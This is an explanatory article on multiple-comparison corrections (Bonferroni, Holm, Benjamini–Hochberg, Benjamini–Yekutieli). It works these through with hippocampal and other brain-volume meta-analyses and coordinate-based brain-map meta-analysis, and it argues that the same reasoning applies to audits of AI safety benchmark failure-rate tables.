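# Multiple-comparison control in brain-imaging meta-analysis and in audits of AI safety results

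## Two kinds of results table, and the problem they share

Running many statistical tests at once creates a multiple comparisons problem. Each test has some chance of a false positive, a result that looks like a real difference but comes from luck, and with enough tests a few false positives are almost certain. Brain-imaging researchers have long dealt with this problem because they compare many brain regions, or many thousands of points in the brain, across many disorders. AI safety evaluators now produce similarly shaped tables, with models along one side and kinds of harmful behaviour along the other.

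### A row from brain research

The hippocampus is a structure deep in the temporal lobe that supports memory, and researchers have measured its volume in people with many psychiatric conditions. Ioannidis (2011), in *Excess Significance Bias in the Literature on Brain Volume Abnormalities*, collected 41 published meta-analyses of brain volumes. A meta-analysis combines several studies of the same question into one average. Eight of the 41 concern the hippocampus, some of them treating its left and right sides separately, and together they make up one row of a larger table:

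| Group compared with controls | Effect size (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|
| Major depression | −0.41 (−0.54 to −0.28) | 51% |
| Bipolar disorder, left | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.26) | 18% |
| Bipolar disorder, right | 0.02 (−0.13 to 0.17) | 11% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder, left | −0.29 (−0.43 to −0.14) | 65% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder, right | −0.28 (−0.42 to −0.13) | 63% |
| First-episode schizophrenia, left | −0.53 (−0.74 to −0.33) | 28% |
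| First-episode schizophrenia, right | −0.53 (−0.76 to −0.31) | 38% |
| Relatives of people with schizophrenia | −0.31 (−0.49 to −0.13) | 42% |

Each cell in the table covers one brain region in one disorder. The studies behind a cell typically scan a group of patients with the disorder and a group of controls without it. In a region-based study, software or a trained rater outlines the hippocampus on every scan and measures its volume. Schmaal, Veltman and colleagues (2015), in *Subcortical brain alterations in major depressive disorder*, did this for 1,728 people with depression and 7,199 controls. The scans came from 15 samples in ENIGMA, a consortium whose member sites process their scans by a common protocol. Within each sample, the researchers regressed volume on diagnosis, adjusting for age, sex and the total volume inside the skull, since people with small heads tend to have small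 hippocampi regardless of diagnosis.

In a voxel-based study, software aligns every brain to a common template and compares the groups at each voxel, a small cube of brain volume, without anyone outlining brain structures. One study therefore involves a very large number of tests. Many such studies publish only the coordinates of their strongest differences. In *Innovations in Meta-Analytic and Computational Methods*, Miller, Farrer and colleagues (2025) describe how meta-analysts build whole-brain maps from those coordinates.

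Raw volumes vary with the scanner and the software, so researchers convert the difference between groups into a standardised effect size, usually Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (mean of patients − mean of controls) / pooled standard deviation

Ioannidis also gives a version with a small correction for sample size. A *d* of −0.41 means that the average patient's hippocampus is 0.41 standard deviations smaller than the average control's. If volumes follow a bell curve, about a third of the controls have a smaller hippocampus than the average patient, so the two groups overlap heavily.

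The brackets in the table hold 95% confidence intervals. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The p-value, another way to express this uncertainty, is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference, an assumption called the null hypothesis. It isn't the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often read it that way. By convention, a result with p below 0.05 counts as significant, so a test of a true null hypothesis comes out significant one time in twenty. When a 95% interval excludes zero, p is below 0.05, so every cell in the table is significant except the two for bipolar disorder.

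For depression, Schmaal and colleagues found a much smaller difference than the older meta-analysis had, with *d* = −0.14, an interval from −0.22 to −0.06 and a p-value of 0.00046. They calculated that a new study would need 802 people in each group to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true effect is that size. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a true *d* of −0.41 would take about 94 people per group. The 31 data sets behind the depression cell average only 36 patients and 32 controls, and a study of that size would detect a true *d* of −0.41 about 38% of the time.

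Low power also makes it risky to read a non-significant cell as no difference. The two bipolar cells are close to zero, yet *ENIGMA MDD*, a review of the consortium's work on depression, describes a gradient of hippocampal loss from schizophrenia through bipolar disorder to depression. Okada, Fukunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Subcortical volumetric alterations in four major psychiatric disorders*, also found a smaller hippocampus in bipolar disorder, using one method on 5,604 people from 14 Japanese sites.

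Pooling studies raises power, but it requires a choice about what to assume the studies have in common. A random-effects average allows the true effect to vary around a mean with variance τ², because patients, scanners and medication differ between studies. It weights each study by 1/(*v* + τ²), where *v* is the study's sampling variance. Large studies still count for more, but their advantage shrinks as τ² grows.

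I² measures how much of the scatter between studies goes beyond chance. Its starting point is a quantity *Q*, the sum of the squared distances between each study's result and the average, with more weight on the more precise studies. If *k* studies differed only by chance, *Q* would come to about *k* − 1, and

I² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / *Q*

The depression cell has 31 data sets and an I² of 51%, so its *Q* was about 61, compared with the 30 expected by chance alone. Ioannidis treats I² values above 50% as large but warns that I² is very uncertain when there are few studies.

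### A row from AI safety

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, divides a benchmark into the phenomenon it should measure, the task that stands in for the phenomenon, and the metric that scores the task. If the phenomenon is willingness to assist with fraud, the task might be a few hundred requests for such help, and the metric might be the share of answers that provide it.

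The evaluator sends the prompts to a model, collects the answers and has each one scored, often by a second language model called a judge model. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of a cheaper way to run large models, uses a typical procedure. The judge, Llama Guard 3, receives the original request and up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the answer. If the judge's output begins with "unsafe", the answer counts as unsafe. The failure rate is the number of unsafe answers divided by the total number of answers.

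Evaluators often report that rate separately for each harm category, a class of unsafe behaviour such as violence or self-harm. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) breaks down results on 1,250 items in this way. Some tables are finer still. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares three models, labelled VA, VA min and SA, on ten scenarios, each of them a single prompt that every model answered 240 or 270 times. Four of the ten scenarios look like this:

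| Scenario | VA | VA min | SA | p-value, VA against VA min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll deduction | 4.1% | 9.3% | 70.7% | 0.016 |
| Former client's credentials | 0.0% | 0.8% | 28.8% | 0.499 |
| Scope of device capture | 2.6% | 4.1% | 67.4% | 0.338 |
| Precursor shipment | 3.3% | 7.1% | 69.6% | 0.064 |

The VA column corresponds to the hippocampus row, since it lists one model's failure rate under several headings. Failure rates already share a scale, so they don't need standardising, and the difference between two percentages serves as the effect size. Confidence intervals work as before. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, for instance, a count of 40 in 1,250 gives a rate of 3.20%, with a 95% interval from 2.36% to 4.33%.

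SA fails so much more often than the other two models that chance can't explain the difference. On the payroll scenario, the p-value for VA against SA is about 10⁻⁵⁷, and no correction for the number of tests would change the conclusion. The gap between VA and VA min on the same scenario is less certain. The rates correspond to 11 failures for VA and 25 for VA min in 270 answers each, and the p-value of 0.016 is starred as significant. But the ten scenarios and three pairs of models make thirty tests, and *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* states that its p-values are not corrected for this. If VA and VA min had identical failure rates in every scenario, ten comparisons between them would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 40% of the time. VA min does worse in all four scenarios above, which is some evidence of a general difference between the two models, but much weaker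 evidence of a difference specific to payroll deduction.

### How false positives accumulate

The same arithmetic applies to 41 tests, the number of meta-analyses that Ioannidis collected. Suppose that every null hypothesis is true, so that no region differs in any disorder, and that the tests are independent. Each test has a 0.05 chance of a false positive, so the expected number is 41 × 0.05, or about two. The chance of no false positives is 0.95⁴¹, or 12%, so the chance of at least one is 88%. The chance of three or more is about a third.

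Real tests are rarely independent. For example, the left and right hippocampus are measured in the same people, and someone with a small left hippocampus will probably have a small right one. Dependence doesn't change the expected number of false positives, which stays at about two, but it usually makes them occur in clusters. The chance of at least one therefore falls somewhat, while the chance of a large number rises.

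Larger tables have more false positives. *Structural brain imaging studies offer clues* compares seven neuropsychiatric disorders across 41 brain regions, which makes 287 cells. Even if no cell held a true difference, a threshold of 0.05 would flag about 14 of them as showing a problem.

The remedy is a stricter threshold, designed to limit either the chance of any false positive in the whole set (the family-wise error rate) or the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant (the false discovery rate). The effect on a real table can be modest. *Cross-disorder comparison of brain structures among 4836 individuals with mental disorders*, a study of Danish hospital scans, reports significant differences between patient groups and controls in 19 of 31 regions before correction and 15 after. The four differences that dropped out may still be real, but the evidence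 for them was too weak to distinguish from what 31 tests can produce by chance.

### Scores without tests

The public record of AI evaluation is far larger than any of these brain tables. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a corpus that in June 2026 held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, some of them safety benchmarks. The corpus has results for 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, a little over 1% of the 3.7 million possible pairs.

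Most of these results are scores without a test. The record format, which comes from *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), requires a score, makes standard errors and confidence intervals optional, and has no dedicated field for a significance test. The same paper found that, averaged over 31 reporting formats, only 30% of rows gave the sample size needed to judge uncertainty. Published papers are not much better. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found that 21 of 28 reported fairness results were single numbers with no measure of variability. One exception is *Mind the GAP* (2026), which studies whether models that refuse harmful requests in text also refuse to carry them out with software tools. It gives exact intervals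 for its rates and corrects for 18 planned comparisons, 16 of which remain significant.

A results table can lead to false positives even if it reports no statistical tests. Readers still look for the cells that stand out, and picking out the worst number is an informal test with an unknown error rate. For example, if a hypothetical model has a true failure rate of exactly 5% in each of 41 harm categories and is tested on 100 independent prompts per category, its worst category will typically show a failure rate of about 10% and its best about 1%. A reader could easily mistake these chance differences for a particular weakness and a particular strength.

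### The argument for borrowing the corrections

Researchers in both fields already use some of these methods, but a full comparison of the two does not seem to have appeared in print. The argument for carrying the corrections over is therefore a reconstruction, and it has four premises:

1. Large tables of results yield false positives unless the threshold for significance allows for the number of tests.
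2. Tables of AI safety results are of this kind. They have many cells, each cell rests on a limited sample of answers, and readers look for the cells that stand out.
3. The errors in these tables are chance errors in fully reported results. Nobody has left cells out because of how they came out, and no fault of measurement pushes many cells in the same direction.
4. The false positive is the costly error, so it is worth missing some real problems in order to avoid flagging cells that have none.

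If all four premises hold, the corrections that brain researchers use should also apply to audits of AI safety results. The premise about thresholds is undisputed arithmetic. The others are claims about how people produce safety results and what they use them for, and any of them could be false. A stricter threshold can't correct for a result that a developer never published, or for a judge model that scores every answer on one topic wrongly. And when an audit is meant to find hazards, missing one may do far more harm than raising a false alarm.

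## Two ways to count false positives, worked on 41 brain meta-analyses

Researchers who correct for multiple tests must first choose which error rate to limit. Suppose they run *m* tests, and the null hypothesis is true in *m*₀ of them. They declare *R* results significant, and *V* of those are false positives. They know *m* and *R* but not *m*₀ or *V*.

For a family, meaning the set of tests over which the researchers control the error, the family-wise error rate (FWER) is

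FWER = P(*V* ≥ 1)

and the false discovery rate (FDR) is

FDR = E[*V* / max(*R*, 1)]

Here E is the expected value, and using max(*R*, 1) instead of *R* sets the share of false positives to zero when nothing is significant.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the FDR because one mistake among many discoveries often does little harm. They still recommend the FWER when a single error can invalidate the whole conclusion, for example when doctors test several new treatments against a standard one and adopt one of them. They prefer the FDR for screening, such as searching many chemicals for possible drugs, because a few false leads only waste some follow-up work.

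### What each rate guarantees

If researchers hold the FWER at 5%, at least 95% of tables will contain no false positives in the long run. A reader can pick out any significant cell, even the most surprising one, and the chance that the table contained any false positive was still at most 5%.

An FDR of 5% is a weaker guarantee because it concerns an average over many tables. If no effect is real in any of them, a procedure with an FDR of 5% flags nothing in 95% of the tables, and everything it flags in the other 5% is false. The share of false positives averages 5% across the tables, but in each table it is either 0% or 100%.

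When no effects are real, the FDR and the FWER are equal, since the share of discoveries that are false is 1 whenever there is any false positive. When some effects are real, a table can contain both true and false discoveries, so the share can be below 1 and the FDR can be smaller than the FWER. Any procedure that controls the FWER therefore controls the FDR too, but the reverse doesn't hold.

The FDR also doesn't identify which findings are false. A list of 14 significant results might contain no false positives, one or two, and nobody can tell how many from the list. The 5% applies only to the list as a whole. Results that barely qualified are more likely than average to be false positives, and those with the smallest p-values are less likely.

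### Four procedures

All four procedures sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each one with a limit. In the table below, α is the tolerated FWER, *q* is the tolerated FDR and *i* is a p-value's rank.

| Procedure | Limit for rank *i* | Limits for 41 tests at 0.05 | Rate controlled | Dependence allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | α/*m* | 0.00122 throughout | FWER | Any |
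| Holm | α/(*m* − *i* + 1) | 0.00122 rising to 0.05 | FWER | Any |
| Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) | *iq*/*m* | 0.00122 rising to 0.05 | FDR | None, or a certain positive kind |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY) | *iq*/(*mH*), where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m* | 0.00028 rising to 0.0116 | FDR | Any |

The **Bonferroni** procedure flags every result with a p-value at or below α/*m*. It relies on Boole's inequality: the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Each true null has at most an α/*m* chance of a false positive, and there are at most *m* true nulls, so the FWER is at most α. The inequality holds however the tests depend on each other. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024), a set of online statistics notes, points out that assuming independence would hardly loosen the threshold. For 41 independent tests, it would rise only from 0.00122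 to 0.00125.

**Holm.** Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, found a way to flag more results with the same guarantee:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with α/*m*. If it is larger, stop and flag nothing.
2. Otherwise flag it, and compare the next p-value with α/(*m* − 1).
3. Continue in this way, dividing by one less each time, and stop at the first p-value above its limit.

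This works because every result the procedure tests before it reaches the first true null is a real effect. There are at most *m* − *m*₀ of these, so the limit at the first true null is at most α/*m*₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the *m*₀ true nulls to have a p-value at or below α/*m*₀. By Boole's inequality, the chance of that is at most *m*₀ × α/*m*₀ = α.

Holm's procedure flags everything that Bonferroni flags and sometimes more, so Holm argued that it should replace Bonferroni everywhere. In one of Holm's examples, ten tests include four very large real effects and two smaller ones. The chance of detecting both smaller effects rises from 43.9% with Bonferroni to 56.5% with Holm's procedure.

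**Benjamini–Hochberg.** The steps are:

1. Give the *i*-th smallest p-value the limit *iq*/*m*.
2. Find the largest rank *k* whose p-value is at or below its limit.
3. Flag the results ranked 1 to *k*, including any that missed their own limits.

Suppose two tests have p-values of 0.03 and 0.04. With *q* = 0.05, their BH limits are 0.025 and 0.05. The second p-value meets its limit, so BH flags both tests, even though the first p-value exceeds its limit. Holm's procedure would stop at 0.03 and flag neither.

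The limits rise because a larger set of flagged results can contain more false positives without raising the share that are false. If researchers flag every result with a p-value up to some threshold *t*, they should expect at most *mt* false positives. If *R* results meet that threshold, *mt*/*R* is a cautious estimate of the share that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure chooses the threshold that flags the most results while keeping this estimate at or below *q*.

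BH is less strict when many effects are real because real effects increase *R*, and a longer list can include more false positives at the same share. If real effects fill the first eleven ranks, the limit for the twelfth p-value is twelve times Bonferroni's. If no effects are real, the larger p-values usually miss their limits, so the smallest can pass only by meeting its own, which is exactly Bonferroni's. In Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations with 32 tests, all of real effects, Bonferroni detected 42% of the effects and BH detected 65%. With four tests, two of them of real effects, Bonferroni detected 62% of the real effects and BH detected 70%.

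*The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) gives a short proof that BH keeps the FDR at or below *q* when the tests are independent. For any one true null, let *k* be the number of results that BH would flag if this null were among them. *k* depends only on the other p-values. BH flags the null if its p-value is at most *kq*/*m*, which has probability *kq*/*m*, and the null then makes up 1/*k* of the flagged results. Its expected contribution to the false share is therefore *kq*/*m* × 1/*k* = *q*/*m*, whatever *k* is. Summing the contributions of the *m*₀ true nulls gives an FDR of *qm*₀/*m*, which is never more than *q*.

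**Benjamini–Yekutieli.** If the tests depend on each other, a true null's p-value can depend on *k*, and the cancellation in that proof fails. Benjamini and Yekutieli bounded the expected share of false positives among the flagged results as follows. A true null has probability *q*/*m* of a p-value between (*j* − 1)*q*/*m* and *jq*/*m*. BH can flag a p-value in that range only if it flags at least *j* results in total, so the null makes up at most 1/*j* of them. Summing over *j* shows that each true null's expected share is at most (*q*/*m*)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*).

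The BY procedure runs BH with *q* divided by that sum, which restores the guarantee under any dependence. For 41 tests the sum is 4.30, so BY runs BH at 0.0116 instead of 0.05. Benjamini and Yekutieli thought this adjustment very often unnecessary, and proved that plain BH also keeps the guarantee under a type of positive dependence in which a higher test statistic for one true null never makes high values in other tests less likely.

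### The four procedures on real data

The main table in Ioannidis gives an average effect and a 95% interval for each of the 41 meta-analyses. They cover depression, bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, autism, first-episode schizophrenia and relatives of people with schizophrenia. The table has no p-values for the average effects, but the intervals contain enough information to recover them. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors (SE) to each side of the estimate, so its width divided by 3.92 gives the standard error. For the putamen, a deep structure involved in movement, the depression studies give an average effect of −0.48 with an interval from −0.80 to −0.16:

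SE = 0.64 / 3.92 = 0.163

*z* = −0.48 / 0.163 = −2.94

*p* = 2 × P(*Z* > 2.94) = 0.0033

*Z* is a standard normal variable. The factor of two makes the test two-sided, because a disorder might be associated with a larger or a smaller structure.

Ioannidis counts 21 significant effects among the 41. Recovering the p-values from the rounded intervals gives 20, because the interval for the globus pallidus in bipolar disorder is 0.00 to 1.01, which gives a p-value of 0.052. At a level of 0.05, 14 of the 41 effects are significant under BH, 12 under BY, and the same 11 under both Holm and Bonferroni.

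Five of those 11 come from first-episode schizophrenia: the hippocampus and the lateral ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity) on each side, and the third ventricle. The others are the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex in depression, the left and right hippocampus in post-traumatic stress disorder, the lateral ventricles in bipolar disorder, and the hippocampus in relatives of people with schizophrenia. The procedures disagree only about the next three ranks, all of them from depression:

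| Rank | Cell | p-value | Holm limit | BY limit | BH limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Relatives, hippocampus | 0.00074 | 0.00161 | 0.00312 | 0.01341 |
| 12 | Depression, putamen | 0.00328 | 0.00167 | 0.00340 | 0.01463 |
| 13 | Depression, anterior cingulate | 0.00607 | 0.00172 | 0.00368 | 0.01585 |
| 14 | Depression, orbitofrontal cortex | 0.01457 | 0.00179 | 0.00397 | 0.01707 |
| 15 | Relatives, grey matter | 0.02284 | 0.00185 | 0.00425 | 0.01829 |

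Holm's procedure finds no more significant results than Bonferroni here. After eleven rejections, its limit has risen only from 0.00122 to 0.00167, and the putamen's p-value, the twelfth smallest, is about twice the higher limit. BH's limit has grown twelvefold by the same rank.

The putamen passes BY so narrowly that rounding could reverse the result. Its effect is reported as −0.48, and it would fail if the unrounded value were −0.478 with the same interval. Passing a strict threshold depends on an effect's precision as much as its size. The anterior cingulate, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, has the largest effect of all 41, at −0.77, but passes only BH. Results vary so much across its eight data sets, with an I² of 84%, that the interval is very wide. The prefrontal effect is less than half as large but passes every procedure, because results are consistent across its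 seven data sets.

BH drops six of the 20 significant rows: the relatives' grey matter, the caudate nucleus in depression, the third ventricle in relatives and in bipolar disorder, the left amygdala in post-traumatic stress disorder, and part of the cerebellum in autism. They drop out because the tolerable share of false positives was set at 5%. At *q* = 0.10, BH would flag all 20, the same list as with no correction. The uncorrected list was not very bad by the FDR standard, since the roughly two false positives expected if all 41 nulls were true would be 10% of its 20 rows.

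Whether the three disputed rows are flagged also depends on how *z* is converted to *p*. Using a normal curve treats the standard error as known, but each of these rows averages only six to eight data sets. A *t* distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of data sets partly accounts for the uncertainty in the standard error. It would raise the three p-values to roughly 0.03, 0.03 and 0.05. If every row were converted this way, BH would flag the eleven stronger results and none of these three. The choice of distribution matters as much here as the choice between BH and Bonferroni. All four procedures also assume the p-values are valid, although Ioannidis found signs of selective reporting in the underlying studies.

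### Correlated tests

The proofs for BH don't clearly cover these 41 tests, because 22 of the rows form correlated left–right pairs and the tests are two-sided. Benjamini and Yekutieli left open whether BH controls the FDR for correlated two-sided tests in general.

Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, proved that the procedure can fail in a setting where statisticians had long believed it controlled the false discovery rate (FDR). The proof uses a counterexample that the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes, in which one shared random factor pushes the true nulls in one direction and the real effects in the other. With *q*, the target FDR, set at 1%, the actual FDR exceeds 1.04% when there are enough tests.

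That excess is tiny, but others can be larger. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) shows that the worst-case FDR is at least 6.3% at a nominal 5%, and that the ratio of the worst-case FDR to *q* grows without limit as *q* shrinks.

There is a ceiling too. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proved an upper bound that holds for any number of tests if the statistics of the true nulls jointly follow a normal distribution. For two-sided tests,

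FDR ≤ *u*(1 + log(1/*u*)), where *u* = *e* × *q* × *m*₀/*m*

At *q* = 0.05 with every null true, Wei's bound is about 41%. For 41 tests, Benjamini and Yekutieli's older bound is tighter, at 0.05 × 4.30, or 21.5%. Wei's bound is tighter only beyond about 1,900 tests.

These bounds describe the most damaging patterns of correlation that mathematicians can construct or can't yet rule out. More ordinary, weak correlation has little effect on the average share of false positives, according to *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not* (Sun, 2026). Sun simulated 10,000 tests at a time, 90% of them true nulls, and applied BH at 10%. The average share stayed at about 9% with or without correlation, but correlation made the share vary much more between data sets. Its standard deviation rose from about one percentage point with independent tests to about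 five points with a typical correlation of only 0.1, so a share of 4% in one data set and 14% in the next would be unremarkable.

Sun explains the stable average as self-correction. When shared noise makes the nulls more extreme than usual, false positives and total discoveries tend to rise together. BH's threshold then becomes more lenient, which makes the excess of extreme nulls proportionally smaller. Sun's theory assumes weak correlation and a very large table in which BH flags a substantial fraction of the tests, so it's only a loose guide to 41 rows with closely related left and right measurements. BY is the safe choice for a researcher who wants a proof that covers those rows, though switching from BH to BY loses two cells here, the anterior cingulate and the orbitofrontal cortex.

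### Whether to correct at all

Some researchers reject routine correction. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) cites Rothman's *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990) as the clearest statement of that view. Rothman, the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*, argues that a stricter threshold avoids some false positives but misses more real effects, and that scientists shouldn't be so afraid of wrong leads that they pass over important findings.

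Correcting for multiple tests can make effects much harder to detect. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 0.05 threshold has a 33% chance at Bonferroni's threshold for 41 tests. BH reduces the chance less, to 66% at the threshold for rank 14, the last rank it flags in Ioannidis's table.

Rothman also argues that routine adjustment for multiple comparisons presupposes a "universal null hypothesis", under which chance is the first explanation for everything researchers observe. Empirical science, he argues, instead assumes that nature follows regular laws.

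*What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, an article in a medical journal, adds that correction makes the meaning of a finding depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. The putamen, with a p-value of 0.0033, would be significant in a paper about the putamen alone but isn't after Bonferroni correction for 41 tests, though the brains and measurements are the same. With BH, the meaning also depends on the other tests' results. If no other p-value were below 0.05, the BH threshold for the putamen would be 0.00122, and it wouldn't be significant under BH either.

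Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, raise a different objection. They prefer using a hierarchical model to changing the threshold. The model estimates all the effects together and pulls extreme estimates towards the rest.

The objection about the universal null hypothesis is the easiest to answer, because Bonferroni and many similar methods control the FWER even when only some of the nulls are true. Frane points this out in a reply to Rothman and other opponents of adjustment, and Holm's proof shows it directly, since it holds for any number *m*₀ of true nulls. A researcher can be sure that many of the 41 effects are real and still want protection against false positives among the rest.

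The better argument for correction is that people don't read all results equally. Benjamini and Hochberg open their paper by observing that researchers tend to pick out the significant results for emphasis and discussion. An ordinary p-value has its usual meaning for a test chosen before seeing the data, but not for the most striking of 41 results. If all 41 nulls were true and the tests were independent, the smallest p-value would fall below 0.017 half the time, so the orbitofrontal cortex's 0.0146 would be an ordinary top result in a table with no real effects. Readers who scan the table for its most striking cells or see only the abstract need a correction, though those who give every row equal attention may not.

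Rothman is still right that a strict threshold is a bad rule for deciding what to investigate further if missing a real effect would do more harm than a false alarm. That is a reason to tolerate a higher error rate and state it openly, but an uncorrected p-value still doesn't accurately describe a cell that someone picked because it stood out. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* recommends that researchers simply describe which tests they ran and why. Following that advice makes correction possible, because a reader who has all 41 rows can apply any of the four procedures.

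The choice of error rate can also change what a study is taken to show. Benjamini and Hochberg re-examined a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The original paper concluded that one treatment substantially lowered deaths in hospital, with a p-value of 0.0095, the fourth smallest of 15 comparisons. That is above Bonferroni's limit of 0.0033, so by that standard the trial doesn't establish the difference in deaths. Benjamini and Hochberg accept the claim because the p-value is below BH's limit of 0.0133 at rank four. But it has that rank, and so that limit, partly because three other comparisons, on bleeding and allergic reactions, had even smaller p-values. An average error rate over a list that includes allergic reactions gives little reassurance to a doctor who is choosing a treatment for its effect on survival.

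Researchers who agree to correct for multiple comparisons can still disagree about which tests form the family. A 1979 study of children with low-level lead exposure reported 35 outcomes in three groups: teachers' ratings, intelligence scores, and verbal processing and reaction times. The study corrected within each group, and critics argued that it should have corrected across all 35. Benjamini and Yekutieli tried both. With a procedure that controls the FWER, six outcomes were significant when the groups were separate and two when they were combined. With BH, nine were significant either way. Each added test makes the FWER harder to control, but BH loses little power in a larger family if the added tests contain real effects at a similar rate.

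BH's tolerance of larger families can also mislead. If someone added 20 rows to Ioannidis's table for differences that nobody doubts, each with a p-value close to zero, the family would grow to 61 tests and every original row would move down 20 ranks. The limit for the relatives' grey matter, for example, would rise from 0.0183 to 0.0287, and that row would pass. BH would then flag 18 of the original 41 rows instead of 14, with no new evidence about any of them.

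## How brain-map meta-analyses correct for overlapping tests

Each of the 41 rows in Ioannidis's table counts as one finding because it covers a brain structure that researchers chose in advance. A whole-brain map has no such predefined units. The software runs about 100,000 tests, one per voxel, and neighbouring voxels give almost the same result. For much of the 2010s, researchers who combined such maps usually applied BH to the voxels. Simulations later showed that this produces false-positive brain areas, and more of them when the real effect is strong.

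### From reported peaks to a map

Full statistical images are hard to get. *Voxel-based meta-analysis via permutation of subject images (PSI)* (Albajes-Eizagirre, Solanes and colleagues, 2018) cites a meta-analysis of 50 studies, only nine of which had images available. The other 41 reported only their peaks, the coordinates where the effect was strongest.

Coordinate-based meta-analysis can work from peaks alone. Its most used form is activation likelihood estimation (ALE), which Eickhoff, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Behavior, sensitivity, and power of activation likelihood estimation*, describe and test. The input is a set of experiments, each of them a single comparison, such as patients against controls. The steps are:

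1. The software replaces each peak with a three-dimensional Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud centred on the reported coordinate. The cloud allows for error in the peak's location. It is about 10 mm wide at half its height, and narrower for experiments with more participants.
2. Each experiment gets its own map. A voxel's value is the highest that any one of the experiment's peaks gives it. Taking the highest value instead of the sum stops an experiment with several neighbouring peaks from counting several times.
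3. The software combines the maps. If a voxel has the values *M*₁ to *M*ₖ in *k* experiments, its ALE score is 1 − (1 − *M*₁)(1 − *M*₂)…(1 − *M*ₖ). The values are small, so the score is close to their sum. For example, 0.01 and 0.02 combine to 0.0298.
4. The software works out what scores would arise if the peaks lay at random places in the brain. A voxel's p-value is the share of those random scores that are at least as high as its own.

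*Extracting Weight of Evidence from p-Value via Bayesian Approach* cautions that the values in the experiments' maps describe uncertainty about a peak's location and are not probabilities in the strict sense.

### Convergence and effect

ALE tests whether the experiments' peaks overlap at a voxel more than randomly placed peaks would. Its null hypothesis is that the peaks have no spatial relation to each other, not that the disorder or task has no effect at the voxel. ALE doesn't use the sizes of the reported effects.

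An effect can be real without the studies' reported peaks converging. If a disorder thinned the whole cortex evenly, each study's peaks would fall wherever noise made the measured difference largest, and ALE would find no convergence even though the effect was present at every voxel. Albajes-Eizagirre and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem, in which tests of convergence lose power when there are effects in several places. An empty region on an ALE map is therefore only weak evidence that there is no effect there.

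Convergence can also arise without any connection to the topic. Eickhoff and colleagues note that some regions, such as the anterior insula, turn up in brain-imaging experiments far more often than others. A meta-analysis of almost any task may find convergence there. The test then correctly rejects the null hypothesis of random placement, but the result reveals little about the task. Studies that search only a preselected region make the problem worse, because their peaks can't fall anywhere else. Yeung, Robertson and colleagues mention a meta-analysis of phobia whose results changed completely when it included such studies (*Trends in the sample size, statistics, and contributions to the BrainMap database*, 2022).

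### Voxels and clusters

There are so many tests only because the software divides the brain so finely. In *Coordinate Based Meta-Analysis of Functional Neuroimaging Data; False Discovery Control and Diagnostics*, Tench, Tanasescu and colleagues (2013) analysed 19 studies of face perception that reported a total of 173 peaks. A voxel-by-voxel analysis turns those 173 coordinates into about 100,000 tests. With voxels 2 mm across, a cloud 10 mm wide at half its height covers about 65 voxels at or above that height. If a few peaks from different studies happen to land close together, dozens of voxels can become significant because of that one coincidence.

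Bonferroni's limit for 100,000 tests would be 0.0000005. It would be valid, but much stricter than necessary, because it makes no allowance for the overlap. ALE researchers have mainly used three other corrections:

| Correction | What the software does | Guarantee at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Voxel-level FDR | Applies BH to the p-values of all voxels | On average, at most 5% of significant voxels are false |
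| Voxel-level FWER | Compares each voxel's score with the highest score in each of many random maps | At most a 5% chance of any false voxel |
| Cluster-level FWER | Compares each cluster's size with the largest cluster in each of many random maps | At most a 5% chance of any false cluster |

Both FWER methods set their threshold using the highest score in each random map. A random map contains a false positive only if its highest score passes the threshold, so if 95% of the highest scores fall below it, 95% of random maps contain no false positives. Tests at different voxels overlap in the random maps much as they do in the real one, so both methods account for the dependence between tests without a formula for it.

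The cluster version first keeps every voxel with an uncorrected p-value below 0.001 and joins adjacent ones into clusters. It then keeps only clusters larger than the biggest cluster in 95% of the random maps.

Even if the voxels met BH's conditions on dependence, controlling voxel-level FDR would not control the share of reported clusters that are false. Suppose a map shows one real cluster of 1,900 voxels and four false clusters of 25 voxels each. Only 100 of the 2,000 significant voxels (5%) are false, but if the abstract lists each cluster as a brain area, four of the five areas a reader sees there will be false findings.

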